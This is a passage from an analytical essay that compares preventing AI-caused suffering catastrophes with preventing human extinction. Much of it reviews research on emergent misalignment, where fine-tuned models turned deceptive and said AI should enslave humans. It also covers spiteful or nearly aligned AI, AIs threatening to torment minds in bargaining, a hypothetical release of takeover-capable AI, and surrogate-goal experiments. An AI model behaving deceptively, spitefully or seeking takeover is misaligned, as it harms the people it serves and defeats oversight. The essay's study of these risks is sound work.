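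The Center for Reducing Suffering's appeal to history is more convincing. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering already, and new technology and a much larger population could let them cause it on the scale of a suffering catastrophe. A century ago, nobody could have pictured what nuclear weapons would do to a city. We can't infer from this how likely such an increase in scale is, and the Center concedes that nobody can calculate the probability. It asks only that suffering risks get proportionate weight, without eclipsing every other concern. The history supports that request because it suggests the risks are too probable to ignore, but it doesn't show that they should come first.

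The funder also has a historical reason to treat the second and third applications differently. Sampson maintains that we must treat hell and the catastrophes longtermists already worry about the same way we treat the mugger. But someone can doubt hell because ancient texts are poor evidence about the universe, or because the threat of hell was useful to those in power, and neither reason applies to what people might do with AI. Suffering catastrophes also avoid the problem that someone can always invent a religion with a crueller god, because matter and energy limit how many minds a machine can torment.

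Other reasons for turning the missionaries away would count against both applications. One of Sampson's critics distrusts claims about hell because they are too extravagant to fit our ordinary experience, and the same is true of claims about trillions of tormented digital minds. If nobody can tell which projects make a suffering catastrophe less likely, trying to prevent one is as intractable as work on hell. Another critic warns that campaigning against a disaster can give someone the idea of causing it. Missionary work is unlikely to have this effect, but a widely read study of how to threaten rivals with the torment of digital minds might well give a ruler the idea.

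## Judging the imposition of a risk of torment on others

A comparison of expected values leaves out who bears a risk, who gains from it and whether those who bear it agreed to it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death counts the same whether a climber accepts it for the view or a factory owner imposes it on the neighbours to save money. Most people judge the two very differently. That difference might provide a reason, independent of adding up welfare, to put suffering catastrophes first.

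### From careless driving to pure benefits

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, builds such a case from the ethics of risk, which asks when one person may expose another to danger. He begins with the philosopher Christian Munthe's idea that creating a risk always counts morally against an action. Someone who stores explosives carelessly in an apartment building has done something wrong even if they never go off. Another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson, thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though good enough reasons can override it. Knutsson doesn't rely on rights and needs only the weaker claim that whoever imposes a risk of extreme suffering has to justify it, and that larger benefits to other people are not enough to do so.

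An old hermit who swims alone in the wilderness might drown, but he chose the risk and nobody else will suffer from it. It is much harder to justify someone risking your life to make himself a fortune, because you never agreed, he made the decision and he would keep the money. The objection grows stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe.

Knutsson also considers the purpose of imposing a risk. Suppose a driver is rushing a badly injured person to hospital, where quick treatment could prevent a lifetime of pain. Driving faster than usual seems right, even though it slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. It would seem wrong to drive the same way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls such a gain a pure benefit, meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad.

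The two drives also differ in how much is at stake, since chronic pain matters much more than a little extra pleasure. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, discusses a better test, based on Seana Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harm and providing a pure benefit. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient to save their life, but not to make them cleverer or better-looking. Even a very large improvement would hardly change our minds. Part of the reason may be that the surgeon could wait until the patient woke up and ask. So the example supports the distinction, but it doesn't show that the purity of the benefit fully explains our reaction.

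Pure benefits are rarer in ordinary life than they seem, because entertainment relieves boredom and convenience relieves frustration. The clearest candidate for a pure benefit is the happiness of someone newly created, who would not have suffered from never existing. Knutsson's argument therefore applies most directly to plans to fill the universe with happy beings.

### Gambling for somebody else's happiness

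A plan to settle space and create trillions of minds would have every feature Knutsson objects to. People alive today would make the decision, and the minds who might suffer could not consent. The harm might be worse than anything now possible, and the gain would be a pure benefit.

He adds an argument about who these minds would be. Suppose the plan has a 99% chance of producing trillions of happy minds and a 1% chance of producing trillions of tormented ones. Two such different futures would almost certainly contain different individuals, so the plan would not give each mind a 99% chance of happiness. The tormented minds would never have had any chance of it, and would suffer because of a risk taken for others.

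This argument is strongest for a catastrophe that affects an entire future. In Althaus and Gloor's mixed future, only one individual in ten billion is unhappy. If any individual could have been among the unhappy, each faced a risk far lower than a newborn child's risk of a life of agony today. Someone who looked only at the risk to each individual would object more strongly to ordinary parenthood than to that future. To explain why the future is more alarming, we have to count its victims, which brings back some of the adding up that the argument was supposed to avoid.

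### What follows for work against extinction

Knutsson thinks the deaths in an extinction would be disasters for the people who die, and that ten billion deaths are worse than ten million, but he doesn't think it is a further disaster that they are the last people. He also doesn't think the absence of future happy people is bad at all, just as he wouldn't call a lifeless planet a disaster. He doubts that a civilisation has value beyond what it does for its members, and compares accepting extreme suffering for a civilisation's sake with sacrificing innocent people for national glory.

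Preventing extinction makes it possible for later generations to suffer. Knutsson finds something selfish in a group that secures its own survival by exposing them to that risk. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe suffering on a vast scale.

But extinction would also harm people who never consented. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". If he is right, the companies are exposing billions of people to a risk of death, partly for their own gain. Someone who tries to stop them is opposing an unjustified risk, as is someone who tries to prevent the torment of digital minds. For the same reason,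 the ethics of risk does not support killing everyone to prevent suffering, which critics say some suffering-focused views would require.

Saving people who already exist is not a pure benefit either. It resembles the drive to hospital, but with eight billion passengers. Knutsson could answer that there may be trillions of pedestrians, and that he approved of the drive only because the added risk to them was slight. That is a fair answer, but then whether work to prevent extinction is justified depends on how much it raises the risk of torment and how we weigh that increase against the lives saved.

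It is also unclear whether preventing extinction imposes a risk on anyone. Someone who pulls a child out of a river makes it possible for the child's descendants to suffer, but if a tyrant torments them three centuries later, we blame the tyrant. Knutsson is unsure what counts as imposing a risk. He suggests that adults who decide not to have a child may not be exposing others to the dangers that the child would have reduced. Someone who defends work to prevent extinction could argue that a rescuer may not be imposing a risk either, if the rescue leads to harm only through what other people choose to do much later.

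The funder with two proposals therefore gets less guidance than Knutsson's conclusion suggests. If the first team wants to stop a company from releasing an AI that might kill everyone, the ethics of risk gives no reason to oppose its aim of saving the people now alive. The objection applies when the team argues that all the happy minds that could exist later make survival worth securing even at a higher risk of torment.

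### Whether parents could pass the test

Parents also expose their children to a risk of terrible suffering without the children's consent. David Benatar, who thinks it is always wrong to have children, compares having them to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. Magnusson considers three principles that might support Benatar's conclusion. All three concern catastrophic harm, by which he means harm so bad that we would question whether the victim's life was still worth living.

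The first principle forbids imposing a high probability of catastrophic harm on people who haven't consented. It rules out Russian roulette but few births, because most parents can reasonably expect their child to have a decent life. The second forbids imposing any probability of such harm, however small. It rules out every birth, but Magnusson points out that it also rules out driving, flying and risky medical procedures. The third allows the risk only if it is necessary for the essential interests of the person exposed to it, such as staying alive or avoiding extreme pain. This explains why it would be wrong to press a button for no good reason if it had a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a major electric shock. The third principle also rules out every birth, because a child who is never created has no interests that need protecting.

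Magnusson thinks only the third has a chance of supporting Benatar's conclusion. Taken literally, though, it would forbid Knutsson's drive to hospital, since the pedestrians don't need the driver to speed. A defender could reply that pedestrians also benefit from living in a town where injured people reach hospital quickly. But the same reasoning could excuse a good deal of other traffic, such as the lorries that bring food to people who walk everywhere.

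Knutsson thinks that imposing a risk on others counts morally against an act but that good enough reasons can justify it, so someone who shares his view can still approve of many decisions to have children. But good enough reasons might also justify preventing extinction at some risk to future minds. An objection strong enough to rule that out whatever the reasons would probably rule out parenthood too. A weaker objection that allows parenthood doesn't settle which of the funder's proposals should come first.

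The two cases might differ in the kind of consent available. Pruss (2026) suggests in *Antinatalism and proxy consent* that parents can consent on a child's behalf, as they do in medicine. Other philosophers argue that we can assume the child would have agreed, or that parents can make up for the harms of life by caring for the child well. Magnusson (2026) finds these replies less persuasive than they look in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*.

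Even if these justifications work for children, they work less well for digital minds. We expect someone who consents for a patient to act for the patient's sake, but the owner of a digital mind may profit from its work. The owner also could not make up for a thousand years of agony. Presumed consent is harder to dismiss, because a mind that was almost certain to have a wonderful life might have accepted a tiny risk of torment. But it would be absurd to presume the consent of a mind that someone creates in order to torment it. Such a mind has not chosen its torment, as some defenders of hell claim the damned have.

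Matti Häyry argues against having children by applying a rule from John Rawls's theory of justice, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of having a child is a life worse than nothing, whereas not having one leaves no child to suffer. Magnusson replies that the rule suits people who have no idea how probable the outcomes are, and parents usually have some idea. Nobody has comparable experience of digital minds, so the reply is much weaker when applied to them. But anyone who applied the rule to every danger of unknown probability would again have to make avoiding hell the top priority.

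In *Improving lives and avoiding harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek give another reason not to turn the avoidance of harm into a strict principle. They examine the harm-avoidance principle behind arguments that climate change makes it wrong to have children. They argue that any theory that accommodates this principle has at least one of three implausible results: it permits people to create bad lives rather than good ones, requires them to harm people just to avoid harming the same people less, or permits any amount of harm without compensation.

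### A Thomist duty of care

A person can reject the adding up of welfare and still regard extinction as one of the worst things we could do. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, first gives the familiar utilitarian case, in which raising the chance of a long and happy human future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a billion lives. Riedener reaches a similar practical conclusion from the ethics of Thomas Aquinas, without the multiplication. He concentrates on cases where humans cause their own extinction and leave no intelligent successors, and gives three reasons against letting this happen:

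1. Humanity has a collective duty to continue the species, and by dying out it would fail in every part of its purpose, for good.
2. Decisions about life and death belong to God. A species that destroyed itself with technology it could not control would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale.
3. Humans are made in God's image and are the most valuable part of the physical creation, so their loss would change the universe in kind.

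Riedener thinks people could accept versions of these reasons without believing in God. He also argues that risking extinction can be negligent even if nobody intends it. A professor who speeds through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting doesn't intend to hit anyone, but still fails to take due care. Philosophers call the duty to avoid such negligence a perfect duty, meaning that people can't make up for violating it by doing good elsewhere. Humanity therefore can't excuse a reckless approach to AI by giving more to the poor, and nobody may murder a scientist to make extinction less likely.

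The first and third reasons count directly against Knutsson's view of a lifeless planet, because they imply that something would go badly wrong even if people painlessly and willingly stopped having children. Riedener sets aside existential risks that consist of extended suffering, so his account doesn't rank torment against extinction. His duty of care could still cover both, since someone who carelessly built machines that tormented people would be no better than the speeding professor.

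It is less clear how far this protects digital minds. Aquinas bases human dignity on the ability to reason and to know God, so a mind that could reason might share in it, while one that could only feel pain would have a weaker claim. If every digital mind were protected, humanity would have two perfect duties, and Riedener's rule against trading such duties for charity doesn't determine which comes first when they conflict.

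### Bliss for strangers and torment for strangers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticized utilitarians at AI companies in his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. One of his examples has the features Knutsson objects to. In it, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control. Some utilitarians at the companies think this would deprive future AIs of too much happiness, so they release AIs capable of taking over. Humanity would bear the risk of extinction, the AIs would get the bliss, and a few employees would have made the decision. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, so the example is a warning about where utilitarianism could lead. Knutsson would have the same reason to condemn the gamble, since the bliss of newly created AIs is a pure benefit.

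In *Eigenism* (2026), Hendrycks recommends a theory of the same name, which adds up wellbeing with unequal weights. An agent multiplies each being's wellbeing by that being's connectedness to the agent, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the results. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's own pattern, such as its memories, values and relationships, the other being carries. When several beings carry the same information, they share the credit for it.

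Suppose a digital mind has a connectedness of 0.2 to you and lives at −100, a life of torment, so it contributes −20 to your total. If its owner replaces it with a thousand identical copies in the same torment, and nobody else carries the information they share with you, each copy has a connectedness of 0.0002, and together they still contribute −20. The reply *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026) objects that, on this view, creating a million tortured copies of a man who is already being tortured wouldn't be bad at all.

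The problem remains even if the victims all differ from one another. The connectedness of all beings sums to at most 1, so even 10²⁵ different minds at −100 contribute no less than −100 at any moment. This cap on badness removes most of the importance of scale. The limit is much tighter for strangers. According to the reply, Hendrycks's rough estimates imply that you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, though he presents the estimates as illustrative and insists that strangers still count. His theory strongly protects some possible victims, such as an uploaded copy of your sister, but it gives little priority to the suffering of vast numbers of unfamiliar minds, which most suffering catastrophes would involve.

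One of Hendrycks's examples suggests that connectedness is the wrong explanation. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than any human's. Most people would say no. But many would find it much harder to refuse if the supercomputer already existed elsewhere, in agony of the same intensity, and the money from the parks would end it. The machine is no less a stranger to Chicago in this case, so Eigenism gives its agony no more weight than its pleasure. As Knutsson would expect, people seem to object more to giving up the parks for a pure benefit than to helping a stranger. A mayor might have to refuse in both cases because the parks belong to the citizens, but that reason doesn't apply to a private funder.

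## Estimating how likely AI is to cause extreme suffering and what prevention can do

The funder also needs to know how likely AI is to cause a suffering catastrophe, and whether anyone can make one less likely. Researchers have proposed five main ways AI might cause one. Each requires a series of events, and preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe.

### Five routes and what each requires

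Digital minds might suffer while doing useful work. This requires that computers can feel, that the useful programs are among those that do, that their work or training hurts, that there are enormous numbers of them, and that those in charge let it continue. The condition about numbers is perhaps the easiest to meet. *Digital Minds* cites Shulman and Bostrom's argument that such minds could reproduce fast enough to vastly outnumber humans within a fairly short time. It is much less certain that the work would hurt. DiGiovanni points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. Even a mildly considerate owner would do this if it were easy, but if it were expensive, the workers would depend on owners who care enough to pay.

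A civilisation might also simulate whole worlds. DiGiovanni imagines one that simulates the evolution of life in fine detail to predict what other intelligent species are like before it meets them. Generations of simulated animals might then starve and hunt one another. Removing their pain could make the simulation less accurate, so the civilisation would have a reason to leave the pain in. This argument fails if a cruder simulation without sentient beings would predict other species just as well.

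Conflict between AI systems could cause extreme suffering in a different way, by exploiting concern for others. Two powerful systems would have to have incompatible goals, and one would have to threaten to torment beings that the other cares about. The threat would then have to fail, and the threatener would have to carry it out. This last step seems unlikely, since carrying out a failed threat uses resources and gains nothing. But a system might make its threats believable by handing the decision to a program that it can't change afterwards.

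DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how two such systems could end up in a conflict that neither wants. Each AI locks its successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may be committed before either learns that the demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. Such a conflict could happen even if both systems served their owners faithfully.

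To cause extreme suffering, a cruel or vengeful person would need an obedient AI, enough power that nobody could stop them, and a desire to inflict far more suffering than staying in power requires. DiGiovanni cites findings that sadism tends to go with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually eager for power and good at getting it. A ruler who believed in retribution might do as much harm without enjoying it, especially if they could impose the prolonged sentences that Roache imagined.

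An AI might also become spiteful itself, wanting to harm others even when doing so sets back its own aims. It could pick up the trait from human writing, or from training that rewards hurting rivals. For this to cause extreme suffering, the trait would have to survive later training and affect what the AI does when the stakes are high, and the AI would have to be too powerful to shut down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot briefly threatened its users. This showed that a language model can write like a vengeful person, which is very different from pursuing revenge.

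In the last route, designers try to make an AI care about suffering and nearly succeed. An AI whose training failed completely would probably be indifferent to suffering, because most possible goals have nothing to do with it. An AI that had almost learned to prevent suffering would pay close attention to it, and a single error could make the AI increase it instead. OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind, when a bug made a language model produce as much badly rated text as possible instead of avoiding it. Testing should catch a complete reversal like that. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness would be harder to catch, because it might seem well-meaning until it began creating minds in large numbers.

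The routes depend on machine consciousness to very different degrees:

| Route | Victims if machines cannot feel | Further victims if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and simulation | None | Workers and simulated creatures |
| Conflict between AIs | Humans or animals whom one side cares about | Copies of them, or new minds |
| Cruel or vengeful people | Prisoners and conquered populations | Uploaded prisoners |
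| Spiteful AI | Humans or animals it keeps alive | Minds it creates to hurt |
| Nearly aligned AI | Humans or animals it means to help | Minds it creates and wrongly thinks happy |

If machines can't feel, the first route disappears and the others could cause much less suffering, because a planet can support only so many humans and animals. For biological victims to suffer far more than all of Earth's past inhabitants, their suffering would have to last a very long time or spread to other planets. If settlers carried wildlife to one planet after another, AI would contribute mainly by making the settlement of space possible. Someone sure that machines can't feel can therefore dismiss most, but not all, of the danger that AI will lead to extreme suffering.

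### The estimates that exist

No credible estimate exists of the probability that AI will cause a suffering catastrophe. Similar events haven't happened often enough to estimate their frequency, and multiplying the probabilities of the conditions required for a catastrophe can give almost any answer. If there are five conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 59%. That falls to about 3% if each has a 50% chance, and to one in 100,000 if each has a 10% chance. Sensible people could put the chance of some conditions, such as digital workers suffering, at 10%, 50% or 90%.

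People who have considered how likely AI is to cause extreme suffering mostly offer comparisons rather than probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks the worst suffering catastrophes are much less likely than human extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose mission is to prevent such catastrophes, writes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called prolonged suffering "quite unlikely" in a 2011 interview quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It. He said the chance of a very bad outcome within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

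Surveys about extinction are more common than surveys about extreme suffering. In one by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who responded gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing.

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, answered a similar question. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most of these people had chosen to work on such risks, so we would expect high figures. The published results include no question about how likely extreme suffering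 is, although respondents could say whether digital sentience deserved more resources.

The 25% can't stand in for the missing probability of a suffering catastrophe because it covers a different set of outcomes. It includes futures where everyone dies quickly and futures where people live comfortably under the rule of AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% and remarked that disempowerment wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. The figure leaves out catastrophes while humans are still in charge, such as a company running billions of digital workers in pain. The probability of a suffering catastrophe could therefore be far below 25%, and the survey gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for it.

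*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, is the nearest thing to a forecast of suffering. The median expert thought there was a 90% chance that computers could have experiences in principle. The median estimates also gave a 20% chance that somebody would create a digital mind with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare by 2030, rising to 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

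Caviola and Saad then asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate the total welfare of all digital minds ten years later. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected it to be negative. Most of the rest expected it to be roughly neutral or positive, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. Optimists suggested that training might make success at a task feel good, and that happy systems might be more productive. Pessimists feared that developers would design systems only to be useful, that training might work like punishment, and that users would mistreat digital minds because they thought they were tools.

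The 20% figure is a share of experts, not the probability of a suffering catastrophe, and some of those experts may have expected a total only slightly below zero. A positive total could also include a great deal of torment. If 99 billion digital minds lived at +2 and a billion lived at −100, the total would be +98 billion. The question also covered only the first ten years, whereas the case for putting suffering risks first depends on a much longer period. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important.

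### Research on malicious traits

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small organization, does much of the work aimed specifically at these routes. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which included hiring one to three empirical researchers. Its executive director had stepped down in January 2025, and the new research director left in August.

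The Center's empirical programme studies personas, which are collections of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. The Center used to focus on suffering caused by conflict, but now also studies sadism, spite and a desire to punish outside conflict. It hopes to learn how training produces such traits and how to prevent them, without having to predict which catastrophe will occur.

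The best-known result is called emergent misalignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. In some cases, up to half of the responses were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. The models may have picked up the character of someone who would secretly write bad code.

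Even harmless training data can make a model misaligned. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

The Center also helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the instruction to always speak Spanish later answered in English, but still in capitals. The method seems to work because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training changes the model's general character less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, but later work found that prompts resembling the instruction can bring the unwanted trait back.

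These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in many other situations, which makes it more plausible that an AI could become spiteful by accident, but they don't show how likely that is. Model output saying that AI should enslave humans expresses a wish for power or obedience, not for suffering. The Center has studied the question more directly in unpublished work on whether AIs trained on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, become spiteful elsewhere. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an earlier plan, also proposed studying punishment policies that would let AI systems deter attacks without becoming vengeful.

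### Making failed negotiations less destructive

The Center's other main programme concerns safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that this holds whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair. They keep their demands and agree only to make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful.

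In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands 50% of the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the negotiation fails and B sets off the device. The outcome changes if both AIs keep their demands but add a fallback to their programs. If the demands clash and the other side has also adopted a fallback, each AI proposes that both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The two proposals match, so the fallback takes effect.

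Suppose each AI values full control at 100, no influence at 0 and the doomsday device at −100. If each has a 40% chance of winning the takeover, the fallback is worth 40 to each. Both are 140 points better off than under the original programs, and neither has lowered its demand.

Making failure less harmful can encourage larger demands. Suppose B has not yet chosen its demand. It can take 50% for certain or demand 80%, which it thinks A is equally likely to accept or refuse. Without the fallback, a refusal is worth −100 to B, so the higher demand is worth half of 80 plus half of −100, or −10, and B settles for 50%. With the fallback, a refusal is worth 40, so the higher demand is worth half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60, and B takes the risk. In this case, an agreement meant to make conflict less destructive would make it more likely.

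A therefore has a good reason to join only if B would have made the same demand had A stayed out. This is hard to verify because it concerns a situation that never arose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies AI systems that can inspect each other's inner workings. Under certain assumptions about what they believe and can verify, each would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. DiGiovanni is still investigating how many of those assumptions are necessary.

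The agreement also protects only the parties to it and whatever they care about. If neither AI minded what happened to humans during the takeover, the fallback could still be terrible for humans. It might even cause more suffering than the doomsday device if the winner went on to create suffering minds. The method is most useful against suffering when the original threat is torment, because the party that cares about the victims then has a reason to insist on a painless alternative. DiGiovanni mentions that the parties could settle a dispute by simulating a war and accepting the result. The simulation would have to be too crude for its soldiers to feel anything.

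### An experiment with surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something harmless. Suppose Bob's AI is as unwilling to let a rival burn $101 of his own money as to let him spend $102 attacking Bob's business. A rival who wants something from Bob then does better to threaten to burn the money, since this puts the same pressure on the AI and costs slightly less to carry out. If the threat fails and the rival carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

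Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a simpler version, in which the AI treats the two kinds of threat exactly alike (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

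The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threats, sampling twenty answers per scenario. They had to adjust the instructions to get useful results, because some models never gave in and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. They then tried four methods:

1. A single prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
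3. A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation that contained only the rewritten version.
4. A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the models treat both kinds of threat alike. The three-step procedure was close behind, and the single prompt did far worse. The three-step procedure has a built-in advantage because the model that makes the decision never sees the threat to burn money and so can't dismiss that threat as harmless. But the older GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

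Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects. An AI with this goal shouldn't, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step procedure changed a model's probability of acting to prevent the burning by at most one to five percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed it by a little over five points when the models could reason before answering and by more than ten when they couldn't, and fine-tuning changed it by about nine. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4 scored about the same as before.

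The results show that a language model can be given a surrogate goal without disturbing much else, at least in simple cases. The models were old by 2026, and newer ones might do better with the single prompt. A more serious limitation is that nobody in the experiment played the threatener. The method works only if a rival believes that the AI treats both threats alike, and a rival might suspect Bob of switching off the three-step procedure as soon as the threat arrived. The models also had only two options, to give in or refuse. A real business might answer false rumours with advertising, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

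### Whether anyone can tell what helps

The most general objection is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of work to prevent extreme suffering. A grant for research on teaching AIs to bargain safely might prevent a war in which they would torment each other's people, but it might also preserve a cruel regime that a war would have destroyed. If the funder has no idea which effect is larger, the grant could do more harm than good.

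DiGiovanni's point about lasting states answers this only if we can tell which of those states are more dangerous, which he accepts could be hard. We could also help later generations, who will know more, by studying the warning signs or building a norm against risking extreme suffering. This assumes that they will have time to act and that we can tell what will help them.

DiGiovanni also co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which proposes a rule that counts against his own cause. In one version, summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk, we set aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better and choose what is best for the rest. Suppose the funder could pay for either pain relief for patients today or research on AI bargaining. The patients would clearly be better off with the pain relief. If the funder can't tell which option is better for people in the far future, the funder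 sets them aside and chooses the pain relief. *Bracketing Cluelessness* concludes that the rule favours helping people in the near term.

Because the rule may require us to set aside different people in different comparisons, it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Kollin and colleagues argue that someone who applies the rule to a whole series of choices can still avoid being exploited. Even if the rule is right, it counts against the bargaining research only if the funder can't tell whether the research helps future people. That is easier to judge for a narrow measure like a surrogate goal than for a broad attempt to change society, because a surrogate goal mainly affects what happens when threats fail. But the example of the greedy AI shows that even a narrow measure can backfire.

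According to its annual review, the Center devotes part of its research to studying when its own programmes would reduce suffering risks and how they could make things worse. Much of this work isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how well it answers the objection.

### How much ordinary alignment work would do

Another objection is that AI alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, already prevents most of the suffering that more targeted work would prevent. An aligned AI wouldn't be spiteful unless somebody wanted it to be, and it would be less likely to start a war that its owners didn't want. *A Case for Model Persona Research* partly accepts this objection, arguing that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and suffering risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the work on emergent misalignment, which suggests that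 AI companies have their own reasons to pursue this research.

DiGiovanni replies that alignment would leave some causes of extreme suffering in place and may make others more likely. People who control an aligned AI might be content to let digital workers suffer. A sadistic ruler needs an AI that obeys, so better alignment would make such a ruler more dangerous. And a small error can make an AI maximise suffering only if the AI is already close to aligned. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce suffering risks. He thinks research on cooperation between AIs is more promising, as are tighter security and internal checks at AI companies to keep dangerous people from seizing control.

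This is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, but it doesn't show that alignment work does more harm than good. An AI that nobody controls might also run suffering minds to carry out its plans, or start conflicts that cause suffering. Whether better alignment lowers the total risk depends on how likely such an AI is compared with a cruel ruler or a near miss, and nobody has credible estimates of how likely any of the three is.

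Separate work is easier to justify where others are doing little. Research on cruel rulers may not stay neglected for long, since 43 of the 59 respondents to the February 2026 survey wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Safe Pareto improvements have attracted much less attention, but DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use them anyway, because they benefit everyone involved. He worries that somebody might rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI ever to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Making an exception for such cases would require little of the developers, so the work could be worth funding even if it is only occasionally needed.

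Keeping an AI from causing extreme suffering may also require less than fully aligning it. DiGiovanni's guide suggests that controlling only a few of the AI's traits could be enough. That seems plausible for suffering caused by spite, but less so for suffering in digital labour, because nobody knows which computations produce suffering.

### When survival raises the risk

Preventing human extinction can make some suffering catastrophes possible, but this objection applies more to some causes of extinction than to others. If a pandemic killed everyone before anybody had built advanced AI, such AI couldn't cause suffering, at least until another intelligent species evolved and built it. A misaligned AI that killed everyone could still cause suffering afterwards, so preventing its takeover doesn't raise suffering risks in the same straightforward way.

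Those who prioritise preventing extinction reply that survivors could keep thinking about ethics, discover what matters most and act on it, whereas extinction would end that inquiry. DiGiovanni answers that this assumes the survivors would stay in control. If groups of settlers left for distant stars before people had finished thinking, the distances might make it impossible to agree on preventing suffering. In many suffering catastrophes, people with ordinary human values would already have lost power, so their survival wouldn't help.

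Space settlement could also reduce suffering by letting people help any wild animals on other planets. If other civilisations care less about suffering than humans do, it may also be better for humans to reach some regions of space first. Nobody knows whether such animals or civilisations exist. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making future settlers more willing to help the animals they find, rather than making settlement more likely.

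## Turning the judgements into a priority

The funder's choice depends on a moral judgement about how bad a suffering catastrophe would be and on factual judgements about what each team can achieve. A simple calculation can combine these judgements. All its numbers are invented, so the funder can't use it to decide which proposal is better, but can use it to see which judgements the answer depends on.

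### The funder's choice in numbers

Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and a suffering catastrophe is worth −*w*. If *w* is 10, the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the good future is good. Suppose also that a civilisation that survives has a 1% chance of a catastrophe and otherwise has a good future. Programme A lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0001. Programme B lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.000001 and raises the chance of a good future by the same amount.

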